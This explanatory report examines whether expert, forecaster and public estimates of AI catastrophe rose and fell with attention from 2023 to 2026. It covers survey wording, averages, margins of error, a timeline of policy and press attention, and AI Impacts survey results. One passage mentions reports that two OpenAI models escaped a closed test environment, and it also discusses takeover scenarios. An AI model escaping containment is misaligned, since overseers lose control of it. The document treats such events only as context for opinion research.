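# Did estimates of AI catastrophe fall as attention declined? Expert surveys, forecasts and public polls, 2023 to 2026

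## Catastrophe estimates, attention, and how the two could be linked

Some AI researchers think that advanced AI could one day kill most people or permanently take control of the future away from humanity. Others find the idea far-fetched. The worry is older than today's chatbots, but it first got wide public attention in 2023. That attention faded in 2024 and much of 2025, then returned in 2026 with a larger audience. Throughout this period, researchers asked AI scientists, forecasters and the public how likely such a disaster is, or how much it worries them. If estimates and concern fell along with news coverage, people may have talked about the subject less because they saw less danger, but if they held steady, people probably just turned to other subjects.

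Checking this takes some care, because figures that look alike often answer different questions.

### What a catastrophe estimate states

A catastrophe estimate is a stated probability that AI will cause a disaster of a defined size, either by a defined date or, in some questions, at any time. People informally call it "p(doom)", often without defining it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that "doom" may cover extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilization, and that there is no standard method for calculating the probability. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports estimates ranging from 99%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, to "effectively zero", by the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun. A gap that wide must be mostly real disagreement. Smaller gaps may come only from differences in what was asked, which is why *How Could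 AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) requires anyone who gives such a probability to state the event, the time span, the setting in which the AI operates, and the evidence and assumptions behind the number.

Surveys of AI researchers usually ask about human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", while several forecasting studies ask about a 10% catastrophe, in which more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end. Either outcome could happen without the other. An engineered pandemic could kill a billion people and leave the survivors in control. Humans could also permanently lose any meaningful say over their future through gradual institutional change, without mass death. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats such a loss of control separately from catastrophe. A person could therefore consistently give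 one outcome a 20% probability and the other 2%.

The deadline attached to an estimate matters as much. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports two well-known estimates. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak about AI risk, put the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10% to 20%, and Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger's estimate is far more alarming, although the numbers are similar, because it covers only ten years and only extinction. If a person's estimates are consistent, extending the deadline can only raise the probability or keep it the same. AI Impacts, which runs the largest repeated survey of AI researchers, uses this rule in its *FAQ* to infer that a 5% chance within 100 years means at least a 5% chance for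 all time.

Some questions also tell respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines HLMI as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A respondent who doubts that anyone will ever build HLMI may still give a high estimate of catastrophe under that assumption and a low one without it.

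The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* shows that the same panel's median estimate for the same outcome can vary 125-fold depending on the deadline and the assumed pace of AI progress. In May and June 2026, the institute asked AI experts for the probability of a 10% catastrophe caused by AI. If AI progresses slowly, the median estimates were 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress up to 2030 is rapid, the medians for those dates were 1%, 5% and 10%.

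Unconditional estimates blend such answers. Write $C$ for the catastrophe, $R$ for rapid progress and $S$ for slow progress, and leave out anything in between:

$$P(C) = P(C \mid R)\,P(R) + P(C \mid S)\,P(S)$$

Suppose a forecaster holds the two medians for 2050, 5% if progress is rapid and 1% otherwise, and thinks rapid progress is 20% likely. Her overall estimate is 1.8%. If a year of impressive new models makes her think rapid progress is 40% likely, her estimate rises to 2.6%, although she has not changed her mind about how dangerous either scenario would be. An estimate with a deadline therefore depends on how fast forecasters expect AI to improve as well as how dangerous they think it is. In a period when AI was improving fast, expectations of faster progress could raise estimates even if forecasters were gradually coming to see AI as less dangerous.

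Small changes in a question's wording can produce logically inconsistent estimates. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 and randomly gave each respondent one of three questions about extinction. The median estimate was 5% that AI advances would cause human extinction or disempowerment at any time, and also 5% that they would do so within the next 100 years. The median was 10% when the question asked about human inability to control AI causing the same outcome. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause that outcome, so, read literally, the narrower event was rated more likely. Different people answered each version, so no individual gave contradictory answers, but a reader who compared the 10% from one year with the 5% from another would mistake a difference in wording for a halving of risk.

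*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a survey of the audience at a Harvard event on the subject, shows a more extreme mismatch. It adapted the first of those questions, and the median answer before the event fell in the 40–60% range, compared with the researchers' 5%. The surveys were more than two years apart, but the gap is not evidence of a tenfold rise since 2023, because the audience had chosen to attend, the question had gained a phrase about AI developing "unimpeded", and respondents picked ranges instead of typing a number. Measuring a trend requires asking the same kind of people an identically worded question at different dates.

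### Probabilities, worry and averages

Opinion polls mostly report a concern share, the percentage of respondents who say an outcome worries them. If 60% of adults worry that AI could end humanity, that does not mean there is a 60% chance that it will. Those adults could all put the chance at one in a thousand and still worry, given the stakes. Grace and colleagues had the same difficulty with experts. They asked 1,345 researchers how much concern eleven AI scenarios deserved, but could not tell from the replies whether "extreme concern" meant that a scenario was especially bad, especially likely or both. A concern share can therefore rise or fall even if nobody's probability estimate changes. In a finding such as "38% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes", the 38% is the share of researchers whose estimates were 10% or higher, though it is easy to misread as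 the probability of those outcomes.

Where respondents do give probabilities, the choice of average matters. If five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%, the median (the middle answer) is 5% and the mean (the sum divided by five) is 7.6%. If the most worried person changes her answer from 20% to 90%, the mean rises to 21.6% but the median stays at 5%. A few very alarmed respondents can therefore raise the mean on their own, which is why means in these surveys are so far above medians (16.2% against 5% for the first of the extinction questions above).

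The median can also stay the same when some people lower their estimates. If the two most worried of the original five both came down to 5%, one of them by three quarters, the median would still be 5%. Something like this seems to have happened between 2022 and 2023. The mean probability that Grace and colleagues' respondents gave to "extremely bad" outcomes of HLMI fell from 14% to 9%, and the proportion giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%, but the median stayed at 5%. An unchanged median is therefore weaker evidence of unchanged minds than it sounds, particularly when many people answer in round numbers.

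### Who answers, and how much is noise

Most surveys on AI risk are repeated cross-sections, which draw a fresh sample from the same population each time. A panel returns to the same people. Datta, O'Muircheartaigh and Scherpf (2020), in *Longitudinal Surveys*, explain that a cross-section supports only estimates of net change, while a panel also yields gross change, the number of individuals who changed their answers. If 40% of adults are worried in both 2023 and 2025, repeated cross-sections cannot show whether nobody changed their mind or 15% of adults stopped worrying and another 15% started. But people drop out of panels, and if those who lose interest in AI are the ones who leave, the remaining members will be more engaged than the population they represent. In repeated cross-sections, the population surveyed may change between rounds. The 2023 researcher survey drew its invitations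 from six publication venues, up from two, although Grace and colleagues found no notable effect on opinion.

Fresh samples also differ by luck. The political scientist Charles Franklin sets out the arithmetic for two independent polls (Franklin (2002), in *The ‘Margin of Error’ for Differences in Polls*). If a proportion $p_1$ of $n_1$ people give some answer in one poll and $p_2$ of $n_2$ in the next, the 95% margin of error for the change is

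$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

His example is presidential approval, which fell from 36% to 32% between two polls of about 1,000 adults in early 2007. Each poll had a margin of error of about 3 points, but the margin for the difference between them was 4.15 points, so the 4-point drop was just within it. When two polls have equal margins, the margin for the change between them is about 1.4 times as large. For polls of 1,000 people and answers near 50%, changes of less than about 4.4 points cannot be distinguished from chance.

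That is a minimum. Langer Research notes that the calculation requires a probability-based sample, and that many published polls understate their margins by ignoring the extra error that weighting introduces. The formula also leaves out changes in wording and differences between those who reply and those who don't. This last problem is a serious concern for the 2023 researcher survey, in which 15% of the people contacted took part. Two polls are also rarely conclusive on their own. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* recommends looking for gradual movement across a series of polls, which can be good evidence of a real trend even when each change is within the margin of error.

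### Why attention might move estimates

Psychological research gives a reason to expect estimates to follow the news. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people often judge how frequent or probable something is by how easily examples come to mind, which they called the availability heuristic. They asked 152 people whether each of five consonants appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but words are easier to recall by their first letter, and 105 people chose first place for most of the letters. In another study, people heard lists with 19 famous names of one sex and 20 less famous names of the other. Of the 99 asked which sex had more names, 80 wrongly chose the one with the famous names. The heuristic usually works well because common things tend to be easier to remember. Tversky and Kahneman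 also suggested, without testing it, that for an event with no precedent people try to imagine a path from the present to the outcome and judge its likelihood by how easily they can do so. A year of vivid scenarios in the press might therefore inflate estimates of AI catastrophe, but people might also underestimate the chance of a disaster unlike any they remember.

The heuristic describes individual judgment. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) described how it could spread through a society. In an availability cascade, people voice a belief, which makes it more prominent and so more plausible to others, who then voice it too. The process is partly informational, because people who know little about a risk adopt the apparent view of those around them, and partly reputational, because people say what wins approval whatever they privately think. A society's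 judgment of a risk can therefore swing sharply without new scientific evidence. Kuran and Sunstein's main cases were scares about pollution and food, but they noted that the same process can silence worry about very serious dangers, and that some cascades do good by breaking public apathy. A cascade is therefore no sign that the belief it spreads is false, a point Lichtenberg made about the surge of alarm in September 2026.

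The two parts of a cascade should affect anonymous survey answers differently. If people's beliefs follow the crowd, their anonymous answers will change. If only what is acceptable to say has changed, their public statements will change but their anonymous answers will stay roughly the same.

### Three hypotheses

Three hypotheses could explain a link between attention and estimates, and their predictions differ once attention has fallen and risen again.

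| Hypothesis | Estimates while attention was low (2024–2025) | Estimates after attention returned (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking: estimates follow attention | Fall | Rise again |
| Stability: estimates do not depend on attention | Stay put | Stay put |
| Reassessment: new evidence or argument lowered estimates | Fall, for reasons people can give | Stay down |

If catastrophe estimates track attention, the public's estimates should swing more than those of specialists who think about AI risk every week. Kuran and Sunstein expected people with plenty of information of their own to resist a cascade.

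A fall in estimates in 2024 or 2025 would count against stability but would not distinguish between the other two explanations. A researcher who said 10% in 2023 and 5% in 2025 may have watched two years of chatbots and concluded that they were easier to control than he had feared, or he may have stopped hearing about the subject. Asking for his reasons helps a little, though people are good at finding reasons for an opinion that drifted. Experts could also have grown calmer first, and journalists lost interest as a result. The record up to 2025 would look the same in all these cases.

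The return of attention in 2026 offers a second test of whether declining attention lowered the estimates. If people had lowered their estimates because they forgot about the risk, reminding them should raise the estimates again, whereas estimates that fell because of a good argument should stay low. According to Lichtenberg, the warnings of September 2026 differed from earlier ones less in their argument than in how many people they reached, which makes it easier to separate the effect of attention from that of new arguments.

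This is not a clean test, however, because AI systems had become much more capable by then. Lichtenberg also describes an open letter from more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, which followed reports that two OpenAI models had escaped a closed test environment. Somebody who raised an estimate in 2026 might have been responding to events like these rather than to the volume of coverage. Estimates that stayed low through 2026 would therefore be strong evidence against the idea that estimates track attention, but a rise would be consistent with either that idea or a revision based on new evidence. Questions that hold the pace of AI progress fixed can remove some of this ambiguity, as can the dates of the changes, if estimates moved before the headlines did. Stable estimates are also ambiguous, because fading attention could have lowered them while faster progress raised them.

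## How attention to AI catastrophe rose, fell and returned

All three hypotheses assume that attention fell after 2023 and later returned. This pattern is well documented for governments but much less so for the press. News about AI risks in general, news about extinction, and policy attention can also move in different directions. A newspaper might print more stories about deepfakes and lost jobs each year while dropping the subject of extinction, and a government might scrap its AI safety rules while both kinds of story become more common.

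### Coverage of AI risk in general kept growing

News coverage of AI's dangers rose after OpenAI launched its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) covers 5,846 articles mentioning AI, published by 18 of the most visited English-language news sites in the six months before and the six months after the launch. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842. Software labelled the kind of situation each sentence described, such as a warning or a risk, and the share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Together, these figures imply that the number of articles with some language of danger rose from about 50 a month to about 377, mostly because the sites published more about AI of any kind. The figures may somewhat overstate the growth, because the researchers found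 the articles through Google, which may favor recent pages.

The passages about danger did change in tone. Two annotators read 400 sentences with danger-related language, half from before the launch and half from after. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other did so in 31% and 67.5%. Much of the change came from sentences about specific misuses, such as fraud and cheating. The share of sentences about broad or unspecified threats also roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% by one count and from 16% to 30.5% by the other. That group presumably includes talk of extinction, along with many vaguer worries.

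Those data stop in May 2023, when alarm was near its height. The best long series that covers later years comes from Shen (2026), *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* Shen searched the 387,051 articles that the *Wall Street Journal* published from 2016 to 2025 and found 7,787 on AI risk. Their share of all articles rose from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025, with particularly sharp growth after 2022.

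The search counted any article that contained at least one of 33 AI terms and at least one of 139 words for risk, so a story could qualify by mentioning a company's AI products in one paragraph and the threat of a recession in another. Shen sorted the articles into 18 recurring topics and read the 20 most typical articles in each. In four topics, three or fewer of the 20 had anything substantial to do with harm from AI. Part of the rise therefore reflects AI becoming an ordinary word in business news. Even so, the high 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with a general decline in attention to AI risk after 2023.

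Company reports also show no lull in 2024 and 2025. According to *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), the share of annual reports that mentioned AI risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 9.8% in 2023 and 41.2% in 2025, and partial figures for 2026 suggest a further rise. Most of these warnings are presumably not about the end of humanity, and companies have legal reasons to mention risks that their competitors mention.

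Search data are a rougher measure of attention. *Why did interest in AI risk and AI safety spike in June*, a forum post about Google Trends, describes steady growth in searches for "AI risk" and "AI safety", apart from a jump that began abruptly on 5 June 2025 and ended abruptly on 1 August. Public interest rarely changes that sharply, so the jump may be a quirk in the data. The steady growth is more informative, although people who search for "AI safety" could be worried about anything from children's use of apps to human extinction.

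### Extinction was a small part of the news

Most articles about harm from AI did not mention existential risk, even in a period that included the 2023 peak in attention. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used the language model GPT-4o to list the harms described in English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 by outlets in 27 countries. Of the 16,312 articles that described at least one harm, 7.24% (about 1,180) mentioned an existential risk, 50.6% a societal risk, such as job losses or election manipulation, and 32.9% a legal or rights-related risk, such as a breach of privacy. The existential category was fairly broad, covering loss of control leading to war or cyber conflict as well as human extinction.

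These percentages are approximate. The team could download only about a quarter of the articles it wanted, because many were behind paywalls or had disappeared, and GPT-4o's labels often differed from those of the human coders. But only very large errors could explain a sevenfold gap between societal and existential risk.

For *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) searched the debate and opinion sections of Swedish newspapers from 2000 to 25 October 2023 and found 74 pieces that were actually about AI. Eleven made an argument about long-term risk, which the coders defined as hypothetical scenarios or existential threats. Another 31 were about short-term risk, and 32 had no central argument about risk. After ChatGPT appeared, pieces on short-term risk increased faster than pieces on long-term risk. No politician wrote about long-term risk, and one mathematician wrote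 four of the eleven pieces, so a change in one person's output could noticeably change the count.

Neither study can show whether extinction coverage later fell. The Swedish articles end in October 2023, and the global study reports a single figure for almost three years. Comparing studies does not help, because their categories differ. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used another classification in a companion study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, which covered 12,385 articles from six countries. They placed 20.0% of the American articles under "AI system safety, failures, and limitations". That is nearly three times the existential share in the global study, but the category includes everything from chatbots with weak safeguards to machines that wipe out humanity. Within it, right-leaning American outlets wrote more about machines wiping out humanity, while left-leaning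 outlets wrote more about chatbots with weak safeguards.

Shen's series has a similar limitation. Shen matched the *Journal*'s recurring topics to seven domains of AI risk, but the domain that includes severe failures of AI systems got no weight in any topic, so the study has no separate series for it. The *Journal* did run stories about extinction, including one about a "Godfather of AI" who was still worried about it.

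*Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) comes closest to tracking attention to extinction over time. It uses an algorithm to find recurring topics in millions of news articles and Twitter posts from 2018 to 2024 and measures how common each topic was over time. One Twitter topic, labelled "Existential Risk", centers on words such as "destroy" and "wipe out". A news topic, "X-risk Campaigns", groups "doomsday" with "autonomous weapons", which is a different worry. The data also stop before 2025, so they miss the year when the policy retreat went furthest and everything after it.

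No published count of coverage of AI extinction risk appears to run from 2023 through 2026, whether from news archives, search data or legislative records. Manifund's *Analyzing media discourses on AI risks*, a funding proposal, describes a study of existential and catastrophic risk in English-language media from 2020 to 2025 that would fill much of the gap, but it has no results.

The claim that public attention to extinction declined therefore rests on weaker evidence. By late 2023, Google searches on existential risk had fallen from their spring peak. Governments changed course on dates that are easy to identify, and people who followed the debate wrote at the time about a backlash. View counts are also available for a few well-known warnings. The decline isn't really in doubt, but nobody can say how large it was.

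It is also unclear whether the number of stories about extinction fell, or only their share of AI risk coverage. Suppose a newspaper ran 1,000 stories on AI risk in 2023, 80 of them about extinction, and 2,000 in 2025, 100 of them about extinction. The share would have fallen from 8% to 5%, and regular readers might well feel that the paper was covering extinction less, even though it ran more stories about it. If vivid examples raise people's estimates, the number of stories they see should matter at least as much as the share. In that case the tracking hypothesis would not clearly predict lower estimates in 2024 and 2025, and steady estimates would be only weak evidence against it.

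### Governments took up the risk in 2023

The first wave of political interest followed several public warnings. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in the development of the most powerful AI models. AI researchers and company heads signed it. A week later, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Time* magazine for shutting down advanced AI development. Bruinsma and colleagues note that much of the media attention after the letter focused on long-term risks and fears of extinction, and that critics such as the computer scientist Timnit Gebru objected that bias, misinformation and lost jobs deserved the attention more.

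Hinton left Google in early May. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and put that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the hundreds of signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both hold the Turing Award, computer science's highest honor. Politicians who mentioned extinction could then cite people who were building the technology.

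Governments acted in the autumn. On 30 October President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. The order also had many provisions on privacy, fraud, bias and jobs. On 1 and 2 November Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the United States, China and more than two dozen other countries signed a declaration acknowledging that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophical critique of one of the main arguments for existential risk, calls the resulting level of international concern unprecedented.

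Lawmakers kept discussing extreme AI risks after news coverage declined. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) collects statements that American politicians made in 2024. Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King proposed a framework for "extreme" risks, meaning AI that could help someone build biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. A bipartisan group led by Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, wanted policy on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) to depend on how likely it was and how dangerous it would be. Representative Don Beyer said that Congress should not ignore people who worried about "the end of humanity". Lichtenberg writes that the claim that AI could cause extinction stayed largely absent from the Senate floor before 2026. These statements are broadly consistent with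 that, since the senators wrote mainly about weapons and AGI, and Beyer, who made the bluntest remark, was a member of the House.

### The retreat of 2024 and 2025

The turning point in the United States was a California bill, SB 1047. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against mass casualties and comparable disasters, and to be able to shut their models down. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* describes the bill as aimed largely at hypothesized existential risks. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

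The federal reversal came four months later, on 20 January 2025, when Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. On 10 and 11 February, France hosted the third summit in the series that began at Bletchley, naming it the AI Action Summit. Vice President JD Vance told the delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The United States and Britain both declined to sign the closing declaration. Within days, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

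Policy attention fell furthest in Washington and at the international summits, but it did not fall everywhere. The European Parliament had passed the EU's AI Act in March 2024, and in September 2025 Newsom signed a law requiring large AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, a milder successor to SB 1047. A survey of American adults in early 2025 would have captured the low point in attention, though one of Californian AI researchers might not have.

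There are two common explanations for the retreat. One, held by critics of the AI safety movement, is that the movement overreached. Techdirt's *2023* called 2023 "The Year Of AI Panic" and described belief in extinction from AI as an extreme ideology that was followed by extreme proposals for regulation. A year later, Techdirt's *2024* described the backlash. By its account, effective altruism, a movement that tries to use money and careers to do the most good, had put $1.6 billion into a network of hundreds of organizations working on existential risk, some of which then asked for more than the public or its representatives would accept. For example, the Center for AI Policy wanted a strict licensing regime, restrictions on open-source models, and both civil and criminal liability for developers. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* makes the more academic complaint that concern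 on this scale needs a correspondingly strong argument, and that recent versions of the argument from power-seeking (the idea that advanced AI systems would tend to seek power at humanity's expense) are not strong enough.

People who take the risk seriously tend to think that politics and industry pushed it aside. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. Investors were putting large sums into AI, and politicians of both parties had come to see its development as a race with China. *What Washington says about AGI* used an AI model to score the public statements of members of Congress in January 2026. It found that both parties were preoccupied with that race and that only about 20 of the 535 members took AGI seriously.

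The reasons officials gave at the time fit the second explanation better. Newsom complained that SB 1047 covered only the largest models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and he agreed with the bill's author that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. Republicans had promised in their 2024 platform to repeal Biden's order because, they said, it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. Neither was a claim that the risk was smaller than people had thought. Vance came closer to that claim in Paris, but he too was arguing about priorities.

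The charge of overreach still has some merit. Academics and open-source developers with no stake in the big AI companies also opposed SB 1047, some because they found its premise far-fetched. A bill that alarms such people is easier to defeat when large companies also oppose it, so overreach and company opposition could both explain the veto. But politicians' stated reasons are a poor guide to their private beliefs, and there are no estimates of the risk of catastrophe from the same officials before and after the retreat. The retreat shows that the subject lost political support, but it is weak evidence that anyone in government came to think catastrophe less likely.

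### The return

Attention began to recover in 2025, well before the subject returned to front pages. In April a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published "AI 2027", a detailed scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and, in one of its two endings, wipe out humanity. In September Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at practically everything.

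Some members of Congress were paying attention to AI risk in mid-2025. At a House hearing covered in Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, Representative Jill Tokuda called superintelligence "one of the largest existential threats that we face", and Representative Dusty Johnson suspected that the testimony had frightened many of his colleagues. Half a year later only about 20 members took AGI seriously, so the hearing seems to have been an early sign of interest and not yet a wider shift in Congress.

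The public mood is harder to date, but views of AI safety researchers' resignation posts on social media give a rough idea. Jan Leike announced in May 2024 that he was leaving OpenAI, saying that safety had lost out to "shiny products". His post received 6.1 million views, according to Lichtenberg. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril", and his post reached about 1 million views in its first two days. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing the company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in a race toward superintelligence. His post passed 100 million views within days.

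View counts are a crude measure. X can count the same person more than once, its algorithm decides who sees a post, and the three figures cover different lengths of time. But the gap is too large for these problems to explain. A warning from a safety researcher at the same company drew only modest attention in February 2026, so public attention changed sometime between then and September.

Among the developments in between, Lichtenberg points to the backlash against data centers, which polls show became majority opposition in February and March 2026. Local resistance blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth roughly $130 billion, in the first quarter. Over the summer the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both courted the industry, moved to pause or restrict new construction. People who already resented AI companies over their electricity bills may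 have been more willing to believe the worst about them, so some of the audience for Coxon's post may have come to it with grievances unrelated to extinction.

The July letter from employees of AI companies also contributed to the renewed attention. Its signatories, who included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. On 3 September, days before Coxon's post, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. OpenAI released its Astra model the same day, and the company's president said the model might qualify as AGI.

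Sanders had announced his bill before Coxon's post appeared, although Common Dreams quotes him citing the post as the reason for it. The post therefore amplified an argument that had already reached the Senate. Several of Coxon's colleagues at Anthropic publicly backed his account, and one called it "broadly accurate". Within about two days Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, had called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour member of Parliament proposed banning the development of "out-of-control" models. Lichtenberg found no comparable bipartisan reaction to any of the earlier resignations and letters.

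OpenAI joined in on 9 September, when it contacted congressional offices and urged members to act, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, a report from an association of privacy professionals. By then the company was lobbying for mandatory national safety requirements, two years after opposing SB 1047, and said it would accept global standards even if they slowed progress. The report's title suggests that Congress was also concerned about cyberattacks by AI systems, so it would be particularly hard to attribute any rise in estimates that month to Coxon's post alone.

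### High and low points

The dates below are more certain for policy than for press coverage. By these dates, the large late-2023 survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues falls near the first peak in attention. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel answered in May and June 2026, after attention had begun to recover but before the July letter and Coxon's post, so its estimates cannot reflect the September surge.

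| Period | Main events | Attention to AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| March to November 2023 | Pause letter (22 March); extinction statement (30 May); Biden's executive order (30 October); Bletchley summit (1–2 November) | First peak, in the press and in policy |
| December 2023 to August 2024 | Senate proposals on extreme risks; Leike's resignation (May); California legislature passes SB 1047 (August) | Probably lower in the press, still considerable among lawmakers |
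| September 2024 to March 2025 | Veto of SB 1047 (29 September); repeal of Biden's order (20 January); Paris summit (10–11 February) | Low point in policy |
| April 2025 to June 2026 | "AI 2027" (April); *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September); Sharma's resignation (February) | Partial and uneven recovery |
| July to September 2026 | Employee letter (July); Sanders's proposed ban (3 September); Coxon's resignation post (the following week) | Second peak, with a much larger audience |

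## Repeated surveys of machine learning researchers

AI Impacts ran the largest repeated survey of AI researchers, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and has published results from the first three rounds. The 2022 round came shortly before the first peak in attention, closing on 3 August, almost four months before ChatGPT appeared. The 2023 round ran from 5 to 24 October, in the middle of that peak. It came after the pause letter and the extinction statement, and ended days before Biden's executive order and the Bletchley summit.

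If researchers' estimates follow attention, they should have risen between those two rounds. The published rounds cannot show whether estimates fell once attention faded, because AI Impacts has not released the only round from that period.

### Who took part

In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. In 2016, 352 people replied (21% of those contacted), and in 2022, 738 did (17%). For 2023, the team added two more machine learning venues, the ICLR conference and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, and two conferences that cover a wider range of AI research, AAAI and IJCAI. It wrote to everyone whose contact details it could find, about 20,000 people, and 2,778 (15%) took part.

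If researchers from the new venues worried less about AI, adding them could have lowered the 2023 estimates without anyone changing their mind. Grace and colleagues looked separately at the 58% of 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML and found that their opinions were very similar to those of the full sample. This check does not account for turnover within the field. Someone who first published at NeurIPS in 2023 could not have been invited in 2022, and newcomers may think differently from researchers already in the field.

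The more common complaint is about who chose to reply, since people who already fear AI may be more willing to fill in a questionnaire about its future. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticizes the survey's framing and the outlook of its sponsors. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund funded the survey, and both also fund work on existential risk from AI.

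AI Impacts has fairly good evidence that the headline result did not arise because worried researchers were more likely to respond. The 2023 invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress" and offered payment, so people had a reason to reply whatever they thought about extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few people quit when they saw the questions about risk. AI Impacts also looked at respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines and had discussed the subject a few times at most. These people are unlikely to have joined the survey because of a long-standing fear of AI, yet their median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as everyone else's.

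Some of the known gaps in participation would tend to lower the estimates of risk rather than raise them. Researchers who had studied as undergraduates in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and those who did gave higher probabilities of extinction. Women responded at about two thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only around a tenth of the people invited. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, suggests that expert surveys may attract researchers who are unusually optimistic about what their field can achieve.

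A constant bias distorts a trend much less than a changing one. If worried researchers were always more likely to reply, and every round overstated the mean estimate by three points as a result, the change between rounds would still be right. The trend is distorted only if the mix of people who reply changes. That could have happened in 2023, when far more researchers had heard the arguments about extinction and could guess what a survey on the future of AI might ask. The vague invitation limits this risk, and a 2022 trial provides some evidence against it. AI Impacts sent invitations under different logos and affiliations, including those of well-known AI safety organizations, and response rates to these first invitations stayed at 8% to 9% whichever logos it used. AI Impacts acknowledges that this was not a careful experiment.

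### The risk questions and the answers

Every respondent is asked to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and to divide 100% among five possible long-run outcomes for humanity, ranging from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Since 2022, respondents have also received one of the extinction questions described earlier, assigned at random.

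The long-run question is better for measuring change because it goes back to 2016 and has by far the largest samples. Respondents are also asked to assume that HLMI will exist, so coming to expect it sooner gives them no automatic reason to change their answer. The question's weakness is that "extremely bad" could mean many things. AI Impacts says it is unclear how much of the probability respondents assign to literal extinction, and some respondents named other disasters in their comments.

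The medians barely differ from one round to the next. The table gives means in brackets where available, and a dash where a round did not include the question.

| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome, assuming HLMI | 5% | 5% (14%) | 5% (9%) |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment, at any time | – | 5% | 5% (16.2%) |
| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or disempowerment | – | 10% | 10% (19.4%) |
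| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | – | – | 5% (14.4%) |

The extinction questions are of limited use for comparing 2022 with 2023 because few people answered them in 2022. The version about AI advances had 149 answers in 2022 and 1,321 in 2023, while the version about loss of control had 162 and 661. With 149 answers, the margin of error on a percentage near 50% is about 8 points, so a moderate rise or fall could easily have gone unnoticed.

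### Estimates did not rise with attention

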